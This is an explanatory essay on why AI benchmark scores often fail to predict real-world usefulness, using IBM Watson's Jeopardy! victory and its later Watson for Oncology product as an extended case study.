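# What benchmark triumphs failed to predict about real-world AI deployment, from Watson onward

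## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The tasks might be exam questions, X-rays to label or bugs to fix in a program. Companies quote the scores when they launch a product. Buyers, journalists and regulators often treat them as forecasts of how the product will do in deployment, when the intended users work with it in the intended setting and the consequences are real. Such forecasts have a mixed record. IBM's question-answering system Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but within ten years IBM had withdrawn the cancer products it sold under the Watson name. Other high-scoring systems have done useful work.

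*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers compared rival computers on standard jobs before choosing one. In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, introduced a similar method in speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their systems on shared public data, and a referee scored every entry in the same way. Researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now check an experiment every hour.

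### Constructs and validity

A speech-recognition test closely resembles the job itself, which is to turn recordings into the right words. Many later benchmarks are meant to measure what psychologists call a construct, an ability such as clinical judgement that nobody can observe directly and that a test can only sample. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct. A mathematics test in convoluted English has lower construct validity than a plainly worded one, because the score depends partly on reading ability. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result outside the test. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if students with higher scores tend to earn better first-year grades.

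Psychologists developed this vocabulary for tests of people. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test, and it distinguished four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of construct validity. Predictive validity is simple to check. In the procedure the paper describes, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the result of interest for the same people, and computes the correlation. Intelligence and anxiety have no outside measure that everyone accepts, so the case for a test of either has to rest on several kinds of evidence, such as whether its scores agree with those from other tests of the same attribute and differ from those from tests of unrelated attributes.

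*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into computer science. One of its examples is software that some US health programmes used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's future care costs, which served as a stand-in for need. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

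A model like this could forecast costs accurately for thousands of new patients and still pick the wrong people. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish predictive validity from the usual check in machine learning, which is testing a model on new data of the same kind. They also insist that construct validity is a matter of degree.

Raji and colleagues made the same criticism of benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. ImageNet's creators described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Anyone could check whether the speech tests of the 1980s resembled the job, but "visual understanding" is not a particular job, so developers have nothing to compare the benchmark with and tend to fill it with whatever data they can easily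 get. Raji and colleagues cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that she saw no sign that years of competition to classify irises and mushrooms had affected botany or mycology. They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to the broad claims people base on them.

### How benchmark papers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the builders of language-model benchmarks had dealt with such criticism. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

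The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed. GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the construct they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about four papers in ten had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared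 their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison a prospective user would most want to see.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A paper that offers no evidence may also describe a good test. But an unexamined choice can mislead, as Bean and colleagues show with several benchmarks that borrow questions from AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

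### From a score to a benefit

Construct validity is only part of what a hospital or a software company needs to know, and the measurement researcher Michael Kane offers a way to lay out the rest. His *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) argues that people validate a proposed interpretation and use of a score, never the test itself, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Kane writes the claim out as an argument, in which each conclusion becomes the premise of the next inference, and then looks for evidence on each inference separately.

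In education the argument runs from marking the answers, to ability across the whole subject, to performance outside the exam, to a decision about the candidate. An AI system usually works through people, so its chain needs a link for them:

1. The system scored well on these items.
2. It would score well on similar items.
3. It performs well on the inputs it meets in use.
4. The people who use it do their work better.
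5. Outcomes improve, for patients, customers or whoever the work is for.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's score, so the score may not predict how it will do on similar questions. A model that has trained on a web page containing last year's exam and its answers may reproduce them and then fail this year's paper. The score then partly reflects memorisation (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). The natural check is to test the model on new questions written after its training ended.

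Kane calls the step from similar items to real use extrapolation. It assumes that a test score "reflects meaningful performance in a real life setting", as the primer *Validation of educational assessments* puts it. A common obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and those it receives in use. This happens when patients send blurred phone pictures to a skin-cancer classifier trained on sharp clinic photographs. Testing the system on the hospital's own cases would show how much accuracy it loses.

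Good answers may still not help the people who receive them. A doctor can ignore correct advice, or abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. A better diagnosis helps the patient only if it leads to better treatment. The strongest evidence on whether a system improves decisions and outcomes comes from randomised trials, which assign people or tasks by chance to a group with the system or a group without it, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the system.

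An example with invented figures shows how much less a system can add in practice than its benchmark score suggests. Suppose a diagnostic system scores 90% on a benchmark, partly because of contamination, and 85% on fresh questions of the same kind. At a hospital whose patients are older than those in the questions and often have several illnesses at once, it diagnoses 75% of patients correctly. The hospital's doctors, working alone, diagnose 800 of every 1,000 patients correctly. The system gives the correct diagnosis for about 650 of those 800, which adds nothing, and for about 100 of the 200 that the doctors get wrong.

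It therefore offers a helpful correction in 100 cases and a harmful one in up to 150. Suppose all 150 could mislead, and the doctors, who have some ability to tell good advice from bad, accept 40% of the helpful corrections and 20% of the harmful ones. That fixes 40 diagnoses and spoils 30, for a net gain of 10. If a changed diagnosis alters the patient's outcome one time in five, because the treatment is often the same either way or comes too late, a net two patients in 1,000 are better off.

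| Invented scenario, per 1,000 patients | Diagnoses fixed | Diagnoses spoiled | Net patients better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described above | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| Doctors accept 30% of suggestions, helpful or harmful | 30 | 45 | −3 |
| The system keeps its 90% accuracy in the hospital | 56 | 8 | about 10 |

The last row assumes that the system is right on 760 of the 800 cases the doctors get right and 140 of the 200 they get wrong, and that the doctors respond as in the first row. The benchmark score is 90% in all three rows. The rows differ in how the system performs on the hospital's patients and how the doctors respond to its advice, neither of which the benchmark tested.

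A benchmark can also lose validity at several stages before it produces a score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines tests of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In such a test, one language model may write the tasks, another may play the customer and a third may grade the result. If those stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this calculation as a rule of thumb with hypothetical percentages, but also cites a real case in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

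### Why benchmarks have worked anyway

Benchmarks have so many weak points that it is a little surprising how much progress competition over their scores has driven. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes up this puzzle in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He grants the critics almost everything and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, use any method they like on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. According to statistical theory, they should keep the test set locked away, because people who repeatedly adjust their models to one test may end up fitting its quirks. Researchers put the test sets on the internet instead, yet ImageNet supported genuine improvements for nearly a decade.

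A shared test can settle an argument between rival methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, a result that helped make funding scarce for years. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its competitors on ImageNet by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. In both cases the ranking mattered more than the exact scores.

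The ranking of models holds up better than their scores. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) recounts that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, models kept their rankings but not their accuracy scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a more demanding test by Hardt's group, which built a dataset called ImageNot that matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. People had carefully curated ImageNet, whereas the group took ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl and selected them only by the text around them. When the group trained the well-known image models on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each model's relative improvement over its predecessors was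 also the same.

This helps a hospital choose between two image-reading systems, but is much less help in deciding whether to use one at all. For that decision, the hospital needs to know how often the system will be wrong on the hospital's own patients, and absolute accuracy does not carry over from the benchmark to them.

Even the rankings are less dependable for language models. Rankings hold steady when all the models have trained on the same data, but today's models train on huge, differing and largely undisclosed collections of text. Hardt points out that a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. One remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing. Hardt also sees a problem with benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking. They behave somewhat like voting systems, and adding a few weak models can change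 the order at the top.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the top systems all score so high that the benchmark can no longer rank them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test for offensive output. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of OpenAI's GPT models, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

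The evidence for stable rankings comes from comparing models with other models, so it does not cover contests between machines and people. A person who takes a professional exam also has abilities that the exam does not test, since every candidate has them. For example, a doctor can see that a patient looks ill or is leaving something out. A system can outscore the doctor on the exam without being able to do either.

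## Watson on Jeopardy!: how it worked and what the win measured

Watson beat two human contestants on Jeopardy!, a quiz show that had been on American television since 1984. IBM already knew such a contest could help its reputation, because its computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Ten years later, IBM's research division wanted another challenge that would attract as much attention. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) also gives a commercial reason. Companies keep much of their knowledge in ordinary written documents, and a keyword search returns only a list of popular documents to read through. Software that found exact answers and showed the evidence for them might help people make decisions in fields such as health care, security and customer support.

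Medicine was one of several possible uses for Watson. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told MD News in *An Exclusive Interview With Dave Ferrucci* (2011) that transforming health care was not its original rationale.

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants face a board of 30 clues worth different amounts of money. The host reads a clue aloud, a light comes on, and the first contestant to press a button may respond. A correct response adds the clue's value to the contestant's total. A wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. Nobody has to press the button, so contestants need to judge how likely they are to be right. But they have to bet money and respond on three "Daily Doubles" hidden on the boards, each open only to the contestant who finds it, and on "Final Jeopardy", the last clue of the game.

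In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues counted 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered less than half the sample, so a system relying on hand-built databases for those types could not have answered most clues. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, and those that the host had to explain.

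### One clue, step by step

IBM called Watson's software DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues explain it using clues such as "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." The rules kept Watson off the internet during play, so it had to find the answer in its own store of text. The store held encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and related passages that the team had collected from the web in advance.

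The software first looks for the words in the clue that the answer could replace to make a plain statement, which here are "this country". The noun "country" gives the type of answer. The software also looks for relations between the things in the clue, in this case a shared border. *Finding Needles in the Haystack* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a clue about a Depression-era "flick" starring Robert Redford and Paul Newman. The software detects two relations, one between each actor and the film, and can look both up in a database. In 2010, however, Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues by looking up the answer.

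Several search engines then look for documents and passages related to the clue, and the software extracts possible answers from what they find. For a few types of answer, such as countries and US presidents, it can also take candidates from a fixed list. The software collects several hundred candidates, most of them wrong, because later steps can reject a wrong candidate but cannot recover a right one that the search missed. The team aimed to have the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for 85% of clues. A quick filter then cuts the list to about 100, for example by checking how likely each candidate is to be a country.

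For each candidate answer, the software searches again with the candidate added to the query, looking for passages that mention Argentina, for example, along with the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then rate this evidence. Some only count the words that a passage shares with the clue, which can mislead. Martin Kohn, IBM's chief medical scientist for care delivery, illustrated this in *Clinical Decision Support* (2012) with a clue about an explorer whose arrival in India had its 400th anniversary in May 1898. An invented sentence about Gary, who arrives in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal, shares many of the clue's words and suggests the answer "Gary". Other scorers compare dates, places and grammar. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon in September 1974, the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974" matches equally well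 for Ford and Nixon, and only a comparison of grammatical structure favours Nixon.

The software then merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines each one's scores into a single confidence value, an estimate of the chance that it is correct. Bolivia scores well on popularity because newspapers often reported its border dispute with Chile, and a simple search engine would rank it first. Argentina scores better on location, supporting passages and source reliability. A statistical model learned how to weight each kind of evidence from old clues with known answers, and with those weights Argentina came out ahead.

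Watson pressed the button if its confidence in its top answer was high enough, given the state of the game. An early version took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and cut the time to a few seconds.

### From 13% to the winners' range

Ferrucci and colleagues measured progress by the percentage of clues the system attempted and its precision, the percentage of attempted clues it got right. The two trade off, because a system that attempts only the clues it is most confident about should make fewer mistakes. The team estimated that a champion-level machine would need to answer about 70% of clues with more than 80% precision, in three seconds or less.

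| Player | Clues attempted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings in his 2004 winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The human figures come from nearly 2,000 past games and count only the clues the winner was quick enough to claim. Watson's figures do not account for competition for the button, so the percentages of clues attempted are not directly comparable. The 2010 result comes from more than 2,000 clues the team set aside for testing.

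IBM's starting point was PIQUANT, a system that four people there had worked on for six years. It ranked among the top five or so systems at TREC, an established question-answering competition, with an accuracy of about 33%. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of clues right. Another system, OpenEphyra, answered 45% of one year's TREC questions but fewer than 15% of the *Jeopardy!* clues. Both benchmarks were supposed to test question answering, but a good result on TREC was little guide to performance on *Jeopardy!*

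IBM had more success adapting its *Jeopardy!* system to TREC questions. In 2008 the unmodified system scored about 35% on them. The team spent a few weeks adding components made for TREC and retraining the part that ranks answers, and accuracy rose above 60%. In a repeat of the experiment in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%, nearly matching the system's accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues. These results were evidence that DeepQA could adapt to a new kind of question, and a reasonable ground for optimism about medicine. But TREC questions, like *Jeopardy!* clues, asked for facts that a document somewhere was likely to contain. Ferrucci and colleagues called the work "just one adaptation experiment".

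A smaller change in the questions also mattered. Ferrucci recalled in NASA's *ASK Magazine* that when a team member sorted the test clues by date, the team saw that Watson did worse on those written after 2002. The show had started making its clues quirkier and funnier around then. This was a distribution shift within a single quiz show, and the team found it only by sorting the clues.

### The match, the button and Toronto

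Watson played two games against Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's most successful contestants. The show recorded the match on 14 January 2011 at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, and broadcast it a month later. Over the two games, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. IBM gave the $1 million first prize to charity.

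Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that IBM wanted to assess Watson on five measures. A slide deck by Ferrucci (2010), also called *Building Watson*, lists them as a broad range of topics, complex language, precision, accurate confidence and speed. The prize money reflects all of these, along with betting and luck. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a few games would not be statistically meaningful as a test of question answering. Three equally good players would each win a third of their matches, so one victory is weak evidence of superiority. The blind test on thousands of clues and the practice matches against former contestants, of which Watson won about 65%, are much stronger evidence.

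The button makes the margin of victory even harder to interpret. The human contestants had to see a light and react, which takes tenths of a second. Watson received an electronic signal instead and could press in about eight milliseconds. The producers insisted that it press a physical button, so IBM built a mechanical finger, but Watson was still faster. People could try to anticipate the light, but anyone who pressed too early was locked out for half a second.

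If three players all know the same 60 answers on a board and one of them always presses the buzzer first, that player takes every clue, although the others know just as much. The real match was less extreme, since Watson did not always have an answer ready in time and Jennings and Rutter sometimes beat it to the buzzer. Still, Jennings said afterwards that "the buzzer is all" for anyone trying to win on the show. Speed is a legitimate part of the game, but it matters very little to a doctor, who can usually wait a minute for an answer.

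Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

Ferrucci offered several reasons why Watson answered Toronto. Category titles often give only a weak hint about the answer, so Watson gave them little weight, and the clue never mentioned a US city. There are also American towns called Toronto, and the Canadian city has an American League baseball team. Watson's confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, and it bet only $947 of the more than $36,000 it had.

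The confidence estimate worked, even though the answer was absurd. The game usually let Watson withhold weak answers, so on an ordinary clue it would have stayed silent and viewers would have seen nothing wrong. In 2010 Watson attempted 70% of clues and got about 85% of those right. When it had to answer every clue, its accuracy was roughly 70%, which implies that it would have been right on only about a third of the clues it skipped.

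### Why the game suited the system

The answer to most clues is a single fact, usually one that is written down somewhere. When IBM tested PIQUANT on 500 clues, the text collection it used contained the answers to more than 90% of them. A clue is a sentence or two long, and nearly all of its words help identify the answer. Each clue has one correct response, which the show's staff know.

The scoring is also forgiving, because a wrong answer loses only as much as a right one earns, and a contestant who stays silent loses nothing. If a contestant has probability *p* of being right on a clue worth *v* dollars, the expected gain from answering is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, though opponents and the state of the game change the calculation somewhat. In medicine, a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson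 Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) pointed out that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on the show but would leave a one-in-five chance of a wrong diagnosis.

The show also supplied a huge stock of old clues with correct answers. Watson needed them to learn how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The list of constraints that Kohn presented in 2012 includes this need for a history of questions and answers, along with fixed content, a single questioner and a three-second response time. IBM could relax some of these with more engineering. A history of medical questions with agreed answers is much harder to get, because doctors may disagree about the right treatment, and the patient's later progress doesn't always show who was right.

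### From clues to patients

Popular Science's article also said that "Diagnosing an ailment isn't really that much different from answering a trivia question". It described a demonstration in which Watson received a patient's details one at a time: blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. As the details were added, Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence. A single case like this can show how a system is meant to work, but not how often it is right.

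IBM's researchers ran proper tests, beginning with Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz that the American College of Physicians holds for trainee doctors. In a typical clue, mutations of "this gene" cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease, and the answer is the APC gene. According to slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, the team adapted Watson by adding medical textbooks and reference works, training it on medical questions with known answers, and writing new components for medical language. The training used 5,000 Doctor's Dilemma questions.

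*Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013), which sets out plans for using Watson in health care, reports its results on 188 unseen questions from a medical version of the game. The correct answer was among Watson's first ten for 49% of the questions before adaptation and 77% after it. Even with ten guesses per question, the adapted system missed almost a quarter of them.

William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, reviewed the study in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine*. He was glad that IBM had finally published an evaluation but thought it was limited. It didn't compare Watson with any other system. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the top result gave the right answer each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and IBM hadn't published the 188 questions. Hersh also wanted to know whether Watson told doctors anything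 new or changed their decisions, which the study didn't test.

Doctor's Dilemma still resembles *Jeopardy!*. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), a paper by IBM's own researchers, describes a harder test. It distinguishes factoid questions, whose answer and evidence are usually stated in one document, from scenario questions, which describe a situation and require the reader to combine facts from several places. In one scenario question, a 63-year-old patient has an expressionless face, difficulty walking, and a tremor at rest that began in the left hand two years ago and now affects the whole arm. The reader must identify the part of the nervous system most likely affected. A textbook will include the fact that Parkinson's disease damages a region called the substantia nigra, but the reader must first diagnose Parkinson's from the symptoms because the question never mentions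 it.

Watson treats a scenario as one long clue. WatsonPaths, the system the paper introduces, breaks it into findings and sends Watson a short question about them, such as which disease causes this kind of tremor together with an expressionless face. It also works backwards from each possible answer, for instance with a question about which disease most often affects the substantia nigra. The answers become points in a network, joined by links whose strength reflects Watson's confidence. If a tremor suggests Parkinson's with strength 0.8 and difficulty walking suggests it with strength 0.4, their combined strength is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88. A further link of strength 0.9 reduces this to about 0.79. WatsonPaths follows all the links and selects the answer with the most support.

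The researchers collected 2,190 multiple-choice questions from commercial exam-preparation material, used most of them for development and training, and kept 500 for a blind test. Each question had about five options. The baseline was a simple text search that counted how often each option appeared in passages related to the question.

| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
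| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted for medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing at random would score 19.8% on the full set. A system that reliably answered 28% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest would score about the same as Watson. For WatsonPaths the equivalent figure is 35%. Watson's 42.0% is better compared with its accuracy of roughly 70% on all quiz clues than with its 85% in the quiz, where it could skip difficult clues. Its accuracy on all clues was still far higher than its exam score, even though the quiz required it to produce the answer itself rather than pick one from a list.

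Subtracting the separately reported diagnosis results leaves 344 questions that did not ask directly for a diagnosis. Watson answered about 37% of these correctly and WatsonPaths about 41%. They included questions about the most appropriate treatment, and IBM's cancer product was meant to choose treatments.

Lally and colleagues explain why Watson struggled with long cases. It did well when one phrase in a short question was strongly associated with the right diagnosis. It did worse when a second finding ruled out the obvious diagnosis, or when that diagnosis left a symptom unexplained. It also treated all the text in a question as potentially relevant, so irrelevant details lowered the score of a correct answer. Medical records contain far more of these details than quiz clues do. WatsonPaths handled both problems better, which supports this explanation. However, it got all its facts from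 Watson, and the researchers expected the biggest further gains to come from improving Watson.

Watson's confidence in its answers was still informative in medicine. Lally and colleagues also calculated a score that is higher when a system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If Watson's confidence had been unrelated to whether it was right, this score would have been close to its accuracy of 42.0%, but it was 59.8%. A doctor could therefore have given more weight to the answers in which Watson was more confident.

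Even this test was easier than clinical practice. Each question listed the possible answers and guaranteed that exactly one was correct. Someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them up in clear English. Ferrucci's slides show that the team knew it still had to move from specific questions to "rich, incomplete problem scenarios" and eventually the entire medical record. In his *ASK Magazine* article, he described plans for a system that would work with doctors, explain its evidence and ask for missing information. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* made the related point that the medicine in textbooks and guidelines is much easier to put into a computer than the way a good doctor thinks.

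Medical programs already had a history of doing well in tests but getting little use. According to the NIST slides, a 1970s program called MYCIN proposed acceptable treatment for serious infections in 69% of cases, better than most specialists. Doctors never used it in practice, largely because entering a patient's details took more than half an hour. Lally and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing abdominal pain that matched experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where it was developed but did not adapt well to other hospitals.

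In theory, Watson could avoid MYCIN's problem by reading the patient's record itself. Someone who helped train Watson in medicine reviewed electronic records with the IBM team, and reports in the NIST slides that the engineers were surprised at how primitive the records were. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose system was well regarded and went back more than 15 years, nobody could search a patient's record for a word such as "rash". Most of the information was free text, with misspellings, inconsistent abbreviations and long passages that doctors had copied from earlier notes. Any doctor could add to a patient's list of current problems, but few removed problems that had passed, and the lists often contained contradictions.

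## Watson for Oncology in hospitals

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train its cancer product, Watson for Oncology. IBM began selling the product about two years later and did more business in Asia than in the United States. Hospitals that used it often had someone type in each patient's details to get around the poor state of their records.

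*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) lists what doctors at a South Korean hospital entered for each patient: age, sex, medical history, cancer stage, any earlier chemotherapy, whether a surgeon could remove tumours that had spread, and the results of genetic and laboratory tests. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, reports that a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida spent about 90 minutes a week entering such data before clicking a button labelled "Ask Watson". It gives the price as $200 to $1,000 per patient.

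Watson graded possible treatments as "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange or yellow) or "not recommended" (red). On its Watson Health blog, IBM compared this to a second opinion from another doctor. Published accounts differ on what green meant. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) defines green as a treatment with clear evidence behind it. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), whose team included IBM employees, defines it as the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred.

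### Where the advice came from

McNamara and colleagues' definition was closer to how the product worked. STAT's reporters found that the recommendations came entirely from training by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. The software searched medical journals only for articles to show beside those recommendations. It also did not learn from outcomes, such as which treatments had kept similar patients alive longest.

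The reporters sat in while three of the hospital's oncologists (cancer doctors) and five IBM engineers trained the system on bladder cancer. The group discussed what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another doctor complained that it was hard to mark anything green without evidence and that nobody had run a trial for every decision, but they still had to choose a colour.

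Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". The hospital's specialists had treated thousands of patients, and Seidman wanted doctors who rarely saw a particular cancer to benefit from that experience. That is a reasonable aim, but buyers needed to know whose opinion they were getting, and some didn't know. A doctor at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed the bias, though IBM later said the remark was about Watson in general.

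*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) includes parts of internal IBM slides from 2017 that give more detail on the training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, far fewer than the 5,000 training questions for Doctor's Dilemma.

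The patients in these cases were also invented. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the project had started with real records in 2014, but IBM decided that invented cases would work better, because treatment standards change quickly and old records reflect old standards. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled, for example, that the guidelines for advanced lung cancer once changed within a week. But an invented patient has only the complications that whoever wrote the case thought to include. In 2018 a senior IBM executive was still telling audiences that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data".

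Watson for Oncology worked differently from DeepQA, the system that had won *Jeopardy!*. DeepQA found and weighed its own candidate answers, whereas in Watson for Oncology doctors supplied the answers and the software looked for evidence afterwards. The quiz victory, and even the modest exam scores of Watson's medical version, showed how well Watson could search text and answer questions, but those abilities did not determine the treatment. IBM's marketing conflated the two systems. A company oncologist wrote on IBM's blog that a system able to win *Jeopardy!* had "quickly become a valuable resource for cancer docs like me".

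Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, said that when he asked about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a drug that doctors normally reserve for cancers that have. It supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. This mismatch would be expected if the recommendation and the evidence came from different sources.

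### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched that of human experts. The experts were usually a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment for individual patients. One of the largest studies, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018), compared Watson's advice with a board's decisions on 638 patients in India. The board had 12 to 15 members, according to The ASCO Post. McNamara and colleagues put the concordance at 93%.

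Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies from India, China and South Korea. Seven of them, covering 1,738 patients, had complete data. The doctors chose a treatment that Watson rated "recommended" for 55.2% of these patients and "for consideration" for another 28.9%, or 84.1% in total. They chose a treatment that Watson rated "not recommended" for 9.6% and one that it did not list for 6.3%. The paper's abstract gives a lower overall figure, 81.5%, but its counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 of 1,807 patients, or 84.2%.

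Agreement varied considerably between cancers. In the table, the two middle columns count both "recommended" and "for consideration" as agreement. Stage IV cancer has spread to distant parts of the body.

| Cancer | Patients | Stages I–III | Stage IV | "Recommended" only, all stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 890 | 90.6% | 81.8% | 61.3% |
| Rectal | 148 | 94.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
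| Colon | 181 | 86.2% | 73.4% | 50.7% (of 837 patients) |
| Lung | 374 | 63.0% | 90.8% | 36.4% |
| Stomach | 107 | 68.8% | 41.9% | 29.9% |

Even these figures hide large differences between hospitals. The 58% agreement in the stomach cancer row combines two studies. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found agreement for 57 of 65 patients at a South Korean hospital, or 87.7%. Subtracting those patients from the total leaves agreement for 5 of 42 patients, or 12%, in the other study, from China.

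For colorectal cancer, Kim and colleagues found 87.0% agreement in South Korea. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, found 66.9% at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, while *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* gives 91% for one in Shanghai. The lowest overall figure came from an unpublished study at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark, where oncologists agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases. The hospital decided not to buy Watson.

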